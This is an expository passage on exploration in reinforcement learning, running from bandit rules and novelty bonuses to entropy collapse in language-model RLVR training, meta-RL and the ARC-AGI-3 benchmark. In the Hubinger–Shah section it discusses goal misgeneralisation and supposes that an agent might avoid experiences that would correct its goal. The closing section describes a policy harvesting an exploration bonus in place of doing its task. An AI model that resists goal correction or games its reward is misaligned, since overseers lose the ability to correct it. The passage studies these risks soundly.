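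Designers can reward progress, but such a reward may be deceptive, meaning it leads away from the best strategy. If the robot earns points for getting closer to the recipient's office, it may follow a corridor that ends at the office's back wall. Every route to the door starts by moving away from the wall, so any small change to its route loses points. The robot is then at a local optimum in the strict sense, whereas the policy in the three-action example was still changing, only very slowly.

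The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used mazes with dead ends like this to argue for novelty search, which ignores the goal altogether. It scores a behaviour $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours seen so far, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In a maze, the distance between two attempts could be measured from where one ended to where the other ended. A robot that has already finished at the back wall scores little for finishing there again, so it tries somewhere else. The method suits a walled maze because the number of places to end up is limited. In an open field, the robot could keep finding new end points without getting nearer to the office.

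### Random choice and the entropy bonus

The simplest way to make a system explore is to add noise to its choices. Under the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, a system choosing among $K$ actions takes the one with the highest estimated value most of the time, and a random one with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\pi(a) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest estimate} \\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

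This rule is poor at finding long sequences of correct moves. If the robot wrongly prefers the other turn at each of 10 forks and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, it gets each fork right with probability 0.05 and all of them about once in 10 trillion attempts. A robot choosing entirely at random would get all 10 right about once in a thousand attempts. The rule also wastes some of the robot's moves for as long as $\varepsilon$ stays above zero.

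Boltzmann choice makes the noise depend on the estimated values $Q(a)$:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}$$

A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the lower-rated action gets 27% of the choices when $\tau$ is 0.1 but only about 0.005% when $\tau$ is 0.01, so the temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards. The rule also doesn't account for how reliable the estimates are, so the lower-rated action gets the same 27% whether its 0.5 comes from a thousand trials or from a guess.

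An entropy bonus instead rewards the policy for staying random. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and training maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) + \tau H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

In the two-action case, the growth rate of $p$ becomes $p^2(1-p)^2\,[\Delta + \tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}]$. With $\Delta = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $p = 0.001$, the bracket rises from 1 to 1.69, so the rare action's probability grows 69% faster than it would without the $\tau$ term. If $\Delta$ were 0.1, the $\tau$ term would make it grow almost eight times as fast.

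Mei and colleagues prove that training converges exponentially fast with this bonus, compared with a rate of $1/t$ without it, but to a policy that no longer always picks the best action. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the policy with the highest reward plus bonus picks the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. They suggest switching the bonus off once the best action is the most likely choice, although their bound on how long it takes to reach that point grows as $e^{1/\tau}$.

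They also point out that an entropy bonus encourages exploration regardless of what the system has yet to learn. The robot gets the same bonus for choosing at random between two corridors it has fully explored as for choosing between two it has never entered.

### Rewarding uncertainty and novelty

Other methods direct exploration towards what the system knows least about. An optimistic agent adds a margin to each estimate and picks the action with the highest total. In the upper confidence bound rule, the total is

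$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of choices so far, $N(a)$ is how often the agent has chosen $a$, and $c$ sets the size of the margin. Suppose one arm of a gambling machine has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and another 0.5 over 4 pulls. With $c = 1$, the totals are 0.82 and 1.58, so the agent pulls the less familiar arm. Each further pull shrinks that arm's margin, and the agent drops it if the results stay poor. Unlike the planning agent of the previous section, it ignores the horizon, so it would make the same choice on its very last pull.

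Count-based bonuses apply the idea to states by adding a reward of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for entering a state $s$ that the system has visited $N(s)$ times, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This works well in a building with 50 rooms. But in a video game, hardly any screen image recurs exactly, so almost every count is 1 and the bonus doesn't help the system choose where to go. The designer then needs a way to treat similar images as the same state.

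Thompson sampling, described earlier as an addition to AIXI, needs no bonus. The agent acts on a hypothesis $h$ drawn at random from its current beliefs:

$$h \sim P(h \mid \text{data}), \qquad a = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid a, h\,]$$

In the earlier two-armed example, an agent that discounted future rewards stopped pulling the unknown arm after one loss, though it still estimated a 16% chance that the arm was better. An agent using Thompson sampling would pull that arm on the next turn with the same 16% probability, so it would never abandon the arm permanently.

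The method can miss useful information because it only takes actions that would be best if some hypothesis were true. The robot would never stop to read a floor plan, for example, if doing so used up a move and delivered nothing. It is also hard to apply the method to large neural networks, because their beliefs can only be approximated.

Random network distillation estimates novelty without any counting. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network $f$ whose weights they set at random and never change. They train a second network $\hat f$ to predict the output of the first, and the bonus is its error:

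$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The second network's predictions become accurate for images like those it has often seen, so a large error suggests that an image is new. The system may still seek out novelty unrelated to its task, as a later section describes.

Researchers in this period often tested their methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring anything. Burda and colleagues reported that their system was, to their knowledge, the first to beat the average human player without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally finished the first level.

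*Go-Explore* (2019) attributed the failures of earlier methods to two problems. "Detachment" happens when a system loses track of a promising area. For example, a robot might explore half of the east wing, then move to the west wing. When it finishes there, it has already used up the bonus along the route back to the unexplored half, so nothing leads it there again. "Derailment" happens when exploratory noise keeps the system from returning to a promising state. A robot with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that already knows the first 19 of 20 forks still takes at least one random wrong turn at those forks in 62% of attempts.

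Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive of the states it has visited and how to reach them. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring, and then explores from there. In the 20-fork example, a robot that always returned to the furthest fork it had reached would need about two tries per fork, or 40 in all, instead of about a million.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported in *First return, then explore* that this approach beat human players on every Atari game where earlier algorithms had failed to. It improved on earlier results by orders of magnitude on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, another hard game. But the method needs a rule for deciding which states count as different. It also needs a reliable way to return to a state, and a physical robot cannot do this by reloading a saved position.

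The effect of each of these bonuses depends on its sign as well as its size. If an error reverses the sign of a novelty bonus, the bonus becomes a penalty for entering unfamiliar places (discussed in a later section).

### Entropy collapse in language models

Training that teaches language models to reason runs into similar problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to a mathematics or coding problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

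$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one solution out of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, like the robot that has never got through all its forks.

Researchers track exploration through the policy's entropy, averaged over the tokens (word fragments) the model writes. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without adding anything to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. The first 200 of the 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

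They found that a simple curve linked accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data, but barely on which of the tested algorithms is used. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy $H$ falls to zero, so the gain remaining at any earlier point is $a(e^H - 1)$. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

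Cui and colleagues do not consider the law universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models and training data. The law also describes training without intervention, and when Cui and colleagues deliberately raised entropy, they found no clear relationship between its level and accuracy.

Entropy falls because of which actions training reinforces. For a small learning rate $\eta$, policy gradient changes entropy by approximately

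$$-\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Entropy therefore drops when the model's likely choices are also its better ones. In the two-action example, it rises until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. A pretrained model already favours many good choices, so entropy falls during most of its training. A few tokens cause much of this drop. In one model's first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

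Other measurements suggest the problem is widespread. *What Broke & Why* (2026) followed a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

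### Why the usual bonus works badly here

Cui and colleagues tried an ordinary entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy rise uncontrollably. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but the model did no better than the alternatives. They also tried a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. This steadied entropy too, but lowered accuracy.

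*PAEC* (2026) argues that because a language model's vocabulary is so large, raising entropy everywhere can shift probability to tokens that make no sense in context, and small errors add up over a long answer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of 1,000-token solutions would contain at least one nonsense token. *PAEC* therefore raises entropy only at positions where a decision matters. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words which steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have higher entropy, and it uses a similar method that adds a capped entropy term to the advantage. According to *STARE* (2026), making the model's sampling more random only delays the collapse.

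Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of them, equal to 0.02% of all tokens, from the update. KL-Cov selects the 0.02% or 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance, depending on the model, and penalises changes in their probabilities relative to the policy that generated them. The table compares the two methods with plain GRPO and with clip-higher, an earlier method that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

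| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

A later comparison was less favourable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods and found that a method's entropy level did not predict how it ranked on accuracy. One method reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics test.

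Clip-Cov had the best average at the smaller model size, but at the larger size its accuracy on that test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its answers ran up to the length limit, and hardly any contained a final answer in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most groups of attempts gave no signal that could have reversed the decline. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once per method, so this may have been an unlucky run.

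They also offer a reason why entropy predicts so little. Average entropy doesn't distinguish between uncertainty among several correct methods, among different wordings of one method, and among mistakes. In their trained models, failed attempts had higher entropy per token than successful ones, so some of the lost entropy may have been confusion that didn't need to be preserved.

### Does the training find anything new?

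Researchers also disagree about whether this training teaches models new strategies or only makes existing ones more likely. Both sides rely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem the model solves with probability $p$ on each try, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a high pass@256 can solve most of the problems within 256 tries, even if most of those tries fail.

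Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing strategies more likely. In one of their runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Across the benchmarks they tested, trained models did better than their base models when allowed a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one difficult test, the base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

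Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. Low entropy is not the whole cause either, because the trained model still fell behind when they raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

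Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise it, but can still narrow the model's range of solutions. When they trained a model for 20 passes through the data, the last 15 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

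After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model could. Training only on problems with no success in eight tries raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Failures alone can provide a training signal if wrong answers earn −1 and the algorithm does not subtract the group's average reward, because lowering the probability of one wrong answer raises the probability of the other answers.

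This shows that an overall decline can hide real gains, but it doesn't show that the gains come from new strategies. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so training could have amplified a strategy that the model already had but used too rarely to show up. Whether the strategy is new or amplified hardly matters to a user who will never sample a thousand answers, but it matters more for judging whether the model explored. On that question, the evidence still seems to favour Yue and colleagues, at least for standard methods and the open models of up to 32 billion parameters used in these studies.

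*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how training can erase a rare strategy without penalising it. If the model finds a correct solution with probability $w$, a group of $G$ attempts contains none with probability $(1-w)^G$. With $w = 0.002$ and $G = 8$, that is 98.4%. The base model could solve such a problem 40% of the time with 256 tries, yet the problem almost never produces a training signal. Updates from easier problems change the same weights, so the rare solution may disappear before training reinforces it.

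Zhou's remedy is to run the base model eight times on each problem and, if every attempt fails, add a KL penalty that keeps the trained model's answers to that problem close to the base model's. Training on the other problems proceeds as usual. Over three runs, this improved both pass@1 and performance with many attempts compared with GRPO alone, but it can only preserve solutions the base model already had. Yuan and colleagues do almost the opposite, directing training towards the problems that Zhou shields from it. Zhou's approach looks safer when the model can already solve a problem on rare attempts, while Yuan's has more to offer when it can't.

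Another option is to vary the model's weights instead of its choice of tokens. Evolution strategies make random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that score well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this covers a broader range of problems than GRPO.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model can solve. They then train the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then apply GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's role resembles that of the mentor in the Mentee agent, because the model gets past its limit partly by copying someone who can already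 solve the problems.

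## When exploration is learned from the task reward alone

A policy with memory may learn to explore without any exploration bonus. Suppose we train the parcel robot in thousands of buildings, have it make 30 deliveries in each, and reward only the deliveries. If it spends its first trip checking unfamiliar passages, it loses some reward on that trip but may gain more on the next 29. Training strengthens behavior that raises the total reward, so it can strengthen a habit of looking around each new building.

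In meta-reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights over many related tasks, and the finished policy then adapts to a new task using only its memory. The best such policy would act like the Bayes-adaptive planner described earlier, though a trained network may only approximate it.

### An experiment without bonuses

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for exploration to arise from the task reward alone. The environment must stay the same long enough for early discoveries to be useful later, the agent must remember them, and training must credit an action for rewards that come much later.

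Their simpler test was a gambling machine with three arms. Each arm paid 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. After every pull, a new machine replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so each machine lasted $n$ pulls on average. The other test was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in $t$ steps earned $1/t$, and after each attempt the grid changed with probability $1/n$.

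The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned it to read a record $h$ of past actions, observations and rewards, and to output an estimate $Q(h,a)$ of what each action $a$ is worth. Their training method, Q-learning, moves the estimate for the last action in an attempt towards

$$r + \gamma_{\text{ep}} \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $h'$ is the record with that result added, and $\gamma_{\text{ep}}$ sets how much later attempts count. On the gambling machine, each pull is an attempt. If a new machine or grid comes next, the second term is zero.

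The second term gives an action credit for information, because a more useful record leads to better choices later. In the earlier example, one arm of the machine pays 0.6 on average, and the agent expects the unknown arm to pay 0.5. A reward one pull later counts for $d = \gamma_{\text{ep}}(1-1/n)$, where machines last $n$ pulls on average and $1-1/n$ is the chance that the machine hasn't changed by then. Always pulling the known arm is worth $0.6/(1-d)$, while testing the unknown arm once and then committing is worth $0.5 + 0.633\,d/(1-d)$. Testing is better if $d$ is above 0.75. With $\gamma_{\text{ep}}$ at 0.9, machines must therefore last more than six pulls on average. If the machine changes after every pull, if the agent has no record, or if $\gamma_{\text{ep}}$ is zero, testing only lowers the expected reward by 0.1.

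The table shows results by block length, which is the average number of attempts before the machine or grid changed. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a player who already knows the right choices. The $\varepsilon$-greedy and Thompson sampling columns give the scores of those two standard methods on the gambling machine.

| Mean block length | $\varepsilon$-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained model, three arms | Trained model, Frozen Lake |
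|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With long blocks, the model beat both standard methods although nothing in its training rewarded exploration. With a block length of 1, its score of 0.043 on the gambling machine was statistically indistinguishable from random play. But no method can benefit from learning about a machine that disappears after one pull, and the standard methods' scores also fell to about zero. The drop therefore shows that exploration had become useless, but does not by itself show that the model had stopped exploring.

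The model also scored lower with less memory. On the three-armed machine, it scored 0.704 with a memory of 1,024 tokens, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. In Frozen Lake, where each attempt uses more tokens, cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 256 lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.120. A model that forgets its results can neither explore usefully nor exploit what it has found, and the score alone does not distinguish between these two failures.

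Records of where the model went give more direct evidence. Over ten runs in one grid, it spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three attempts and 0.2% from the eighth attempt on. It began to reach the goal only after the first three attempts, and in some runs it never found it. Even late in the runs, it spent most of its time on the starting square and the one next to it, often walking into walls.

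### Exploring without looking ahead

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they set $\gamma_{\text{ep}}$ to zero, which stopped training from crediting an action for rewards in later attempts. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake but hardly changed on the three-armed machine.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was doing something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a randomly drawn guess about the world. The model's estimate of an arm's payoff should settle near the average, but it may vary with irrelevant details of the record, such as the order of old results. The model might then estimate an arm worth about 0.5 at 0.7 from one record and 0.4 from another, so it would sometimes try that arm. As evidence about the arm accumulates, the estimates vary less and the choices become more consistent. In line with this, the model's choices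 on the same machine differed widely between runs at first and later converged. Rentschler and Roberts call the effect pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the mechanism.

A simpler effect may also have contributed. If all three arms are unknown and equally promising, an agent that cares only about the next pull will leave an arm after an early loss, because its estimate for that arm drops from 1/2 to 1/3 while the other two stay at 1/2. The agent gathers information this way without valuing it, so three similar arms are a weak test of whether exploration needs long-term credit. A better test would include a safe arm good enough to keep a short-sighted agent from trying the others.

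The paper's title also overstates what the experiment shows. Rentschler and Roberts produced all the training data in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random. The model saw the results of every arm about equally often, so it never had to discover a rare action. The experimenters supplied the across-episode exploration, and the model learned only the within-episode kind. Random play occasionally reaches the goal of a small grid, but it would hardly ever succeed in the building with 20 forks, and the training data would contain almost nothing to learn from.

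### How training can teach an agent not to explore

When a policy has to gather its own training data, the task reward can discourage exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem using a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients earns the robot nothing unless it can already cook with them, but it cannot learn to cook until it finds them. Early in training it can do neither. If it happens to search the cupboards well but then ruins the meal, the low reward makes it less likely to search next time.

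The earlier two-armed machine shows how reliable an agent must be before exploring helps. An agent that tests the unknown arm and always acts on the result averages 0.633 on later pulls. Suppose instead that it acts on the result with probability $q$ and otherwise picks an arm at random, which averages 0.55. Its overall average is then $0.55 + 0.083q$, which exceeds the known arm's 0.6 only if $q$ is above 0.6. A less reliable agent earns less by testing than by pulling the known arm, however many pulls it has left, so training pushes it towards the known arm. Once it stops testing, it gets no practice in using test results, so training does not raise $q$.

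Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this trap in practice. They used a machine in which one arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others gave 0 on average, although the best of them usually gave much more. They trained RL², a standard method that rewards a policy with memory for its total over all pulls. In four of five training runs, the policy learned to pull only the safe arm, which earned exactly 50 over 100 pulls. When Norman and Clune lowered the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore well. The change only reduced the available rewards, yet the policy did better because trying other arms no longer meant giving up a guaranteed 0.5.

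Their other tests gave similar results. In one, an agent could move around a dark room where rewards ranged from −4 to 2. New rewards averaged −1 and only a third were positive, so a first visit was worthwhile only if the agent could return to the good ones more than three times. Agents trained with RL² or VariBAD, another method, rarely moved. In a maze where most of the reward locations were traps, both learned to spin in place and earned exactly 0 in every run. A third method, HyperX, adds a novelty bonus that shrinks to zero during training, but it did little better. Such a bonus helps a system find rewards it would otherwise miss, but in these tests the task reward trained the agent to stay away from them.

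Both groups solved the problem by training exploration separately. Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, uses one policy to explore and another to exploit. It scores the exploring policy by how well the exploiting policy does afterwards, and ignores what the exploring policy earns. After training, the system explores for a fixed number of attempts and then switches to exploiting. On the machine with the safe arm, it earned 127.7 over 100 pulls, compared with 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. Training doesn't penalize the exploring policy for losses, so Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying out a recipe.

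Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, goes further and pays for information directly. During training, each kitchen has an identification number. The cooking policy learns with the help of a summary $z$ of that number, and a penalty removes from $z$ whatever the policy doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls. A separate exploring policy then receives, at each step,

$$\log\frac{q(z \mid \text{record after the step})}{q(z \mid \text{record before the step})} - c$$

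where $q$ is a learned estimate of how likely $z$ is given what the robot has seen, and $c$ is a small cost for taking the step. If opening a cupboard doubles the probability of the correct summary, the robot earns $\log 2$, about 0.69, minus $c$. It can earn this before it has learned to cook.

In one of their tests, four coloured buses went to different places, and a map showed each bus's destination. DREAM learned to read the map first. Two methods trained only on the final reward scored no better than an agent that did not explore at all. Thompson sampling would also have failed to read the map, for the same reason that the parcel robot would never stop to read a floor plan. In a simplified setting, Liu and colleagues proved that DREAM needs exponentially fewer training attempts as the number of steps grows. But DREAM needs the identification numbers during training, when it also rewards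 information as an end, though only information the task requires.

These results are compatible with those of Rentschler and Roberts, whose random data included every arm whether or not the model could yet use the information. Their model could learn to exploit first, and its estimate of the value of information then rose. The task reward alone can therefore teach a policy to explore, but does so much less reliably when the policy collects its own data and exploring lowers its reward at first.

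### Exploring towards a single goal

Some systems explore without a bonus or even a task reward. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, an agent receives one target state, such as a location in a maze, and no feedback on whether it is getting closer. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied why the agent explores anyway.

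The agent represents every state $s$ as a vector $\psi(s)$, and learns which states tend to follow which actions. It then prefers actions that seem likely to lead to the goal $g$. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how well the vectors fit the data, this is equivalent to maximising an implicit reward of

$$\psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

This number is high when a state's vector points in nearly the same direction as the goal's. At the start of training all the vectors are similar, so the number is high everywhere and the agent heads towards one of these states. If it travels through a region without finding the goal, training moves that region's vectors away from the goal's, and the agent becomes less likely to return there. Once the agent does reach the goal, the vectors of the states along its route become more similar to the goal's, and the agent starts to repeat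 the route.

The process resembles R-MAX, an older algorithm that treats every unfamiliar state as giving the maximum reward until the agent has tried it. Here the optimism comes from how the vectors are initialised, and it disappears where the evidence contradicts it. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced the behaviour without a neural network, using a table with one vector per state. When they replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. This suggests that much of the efficiency comes from the compressed vectors, which force states to share a limited number of dimensions.

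The method still adds an incentive to the task reward, an entropy term that keeps the agent's choices somewhat random. It explores mainly across episodes, since the vectors change through training updates and not through the agent's memory of a single attempt. The experiments covered only tasks where the agent has to reach a given state, and there is no proof yet that the method learns efficiently in general.

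In one experiment, the researchers gave a patch of the maze the same vector as the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even on attempts when it later reached the real goal. It was looking for whatever it represented as goal-like, and the designers' goal mattered only to the extent that it matched that representation.

### Whose goal the exploration serves

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that this limitation applies to instrumental exploration in general. An agent that explores as a means to a goal it has already learned looks for information that helps it achieve that goal, and has no such reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong.

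In Hubinger's example, designers want a model to reach the exit of a maze. A green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, and the model learns to look for the arrow instead. The designers then put it in a larger maze where the arrow is away from the exit. Instrumental exploration helps the model find the arrow sooner, but it doesn't lead the model to try both the arrow and the exit to find out which one its designers meant. Hubinger distinguishes capability exploration, which makes an agent better at pursuing its goal, from objective exploration, which helps to correct the goal. An agent that gets only the first may become better at pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that understood its training might even have reason to avoid experiences that would change its goal.

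Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument confused two kinds of exploration. Across episodes, the training algorithm explores, so the agent's learned goal cannot bias the search. In the maze, random noise could take the model to the exit whether or not its goal was to get there, and a reward at the exit would then start to change its behaviour. Within an episode, the policy does choose what to investigate, but Shah saw nothing new in that. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, learned to check a powerful monster's health because its designers had varied it between training games.

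He also pointed out that an agent that is uncertain about its objective can explore it for ordinary instrumental reasons. A model that gave equal probability to "reach the arrow" and "reach the exit" would gain by finding out which was right, just as the agent in the penicillin example gained from an allergy test.

Hubinger accepted the distinction between the two kinds of exploration, but replied that it blurs when a system keeps learning after release, because the system then has to balance doing its present task well against gathering data for later updates. He also doubted that designers would know what range of possible goals to make an agent uncertain about, or how to check that it was uncertain. Shah suggested asking whether the training process itself gives the policy an incentive to explore, a test that doesn't depend on where an episode ends.

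Shah's objection seems right for most of the training methods described so far, in which noise or a bonus supplies the variety. But Hubinger's point still holds for what the policy does on its own. If the rare attempts that could correct a goal come only from noise, they become rarer as training reduces the noise. And as long as every training maze has its arrow at the exit, no amount of exploration can show whether the reward is for reaching the arrow or the exit.

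### Games with unstated goals

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an agent can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the agent had to learn in earlier ones. The foundation checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the introductory one, so an agent has to learn from the results of its moves.

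The score compares the number of actions an agent uses, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$. An agent that completes a level earns

$$\left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

and one that fails the level earns nothing. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Every game in the benchmark is one that at least two members of the public solved completely on their first encounter with it.

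| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the models tested at the benchmark's launch. The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%. The successor's 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a smaller team, Tufa Labs, won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. That result is weaker evidence of learned exploration,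 because a team can build its own ideas about how to explore into a system made for the competition.

The two setups differ in what the model can retain. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the standard setup, where, according to The Decoder, its reasoning disappeared after each action. OpenAI said the same model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 once it could keep its reasoning. Much of the gap between setups therefore seems to come from losing information gained in earlier moves, and less from choosing uninformative moves. This fits Rentschler and Roberts's finding that exploration is of little use without enough memory.

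On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had figured out how a game works, it usually finished about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve.

The score adds the moves an agent makes to learn about a game to the moves it makes to win. An agent that runs 15 careful tests and then wins in 15 moves gets the same score as one that wanders towards the right answer in 30. The score doesn't count thinking, so an agent can also do well by inferring the rules from the picture and testing very little. The games are deterministic and have definite endings, and the worst a mistake can do is waste some moves or fail a level, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would explore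 sensibly where a test could do permanent damage.

A high score on the benchmark also doesn't show how much of a model's exploration came from task rewards or exploration bonuses and how much came from earlier training on human writing. Models like these learn from vast amounts of that writing before any reinforcement learning, and it includes many accounts of people working out how things function.

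The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Finding out what counts as winning therefore serves a goal the model already has, as in Shah's case of an agent that is uncertain about its objective, though it might look like objective exploration in Hubinger's sense. To test for objective exploration, an experimenter would have to train a model to want the wrong thing, like the green arrow, and see whether it ever checked if that was the right goal.

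## What goes wrong when a means is rewarded as an end

When designers add an exploration bonus $b_t$ with weight $\lambda$ to the task reward $r_t$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t + \lambda b_t)\Big]$$

The parcel robot can raise this total by finding a quicker route, but also by finding a place where it keeps receiving the bonus. The policy that maximizes the total may therefore be poor at delivering parcels.

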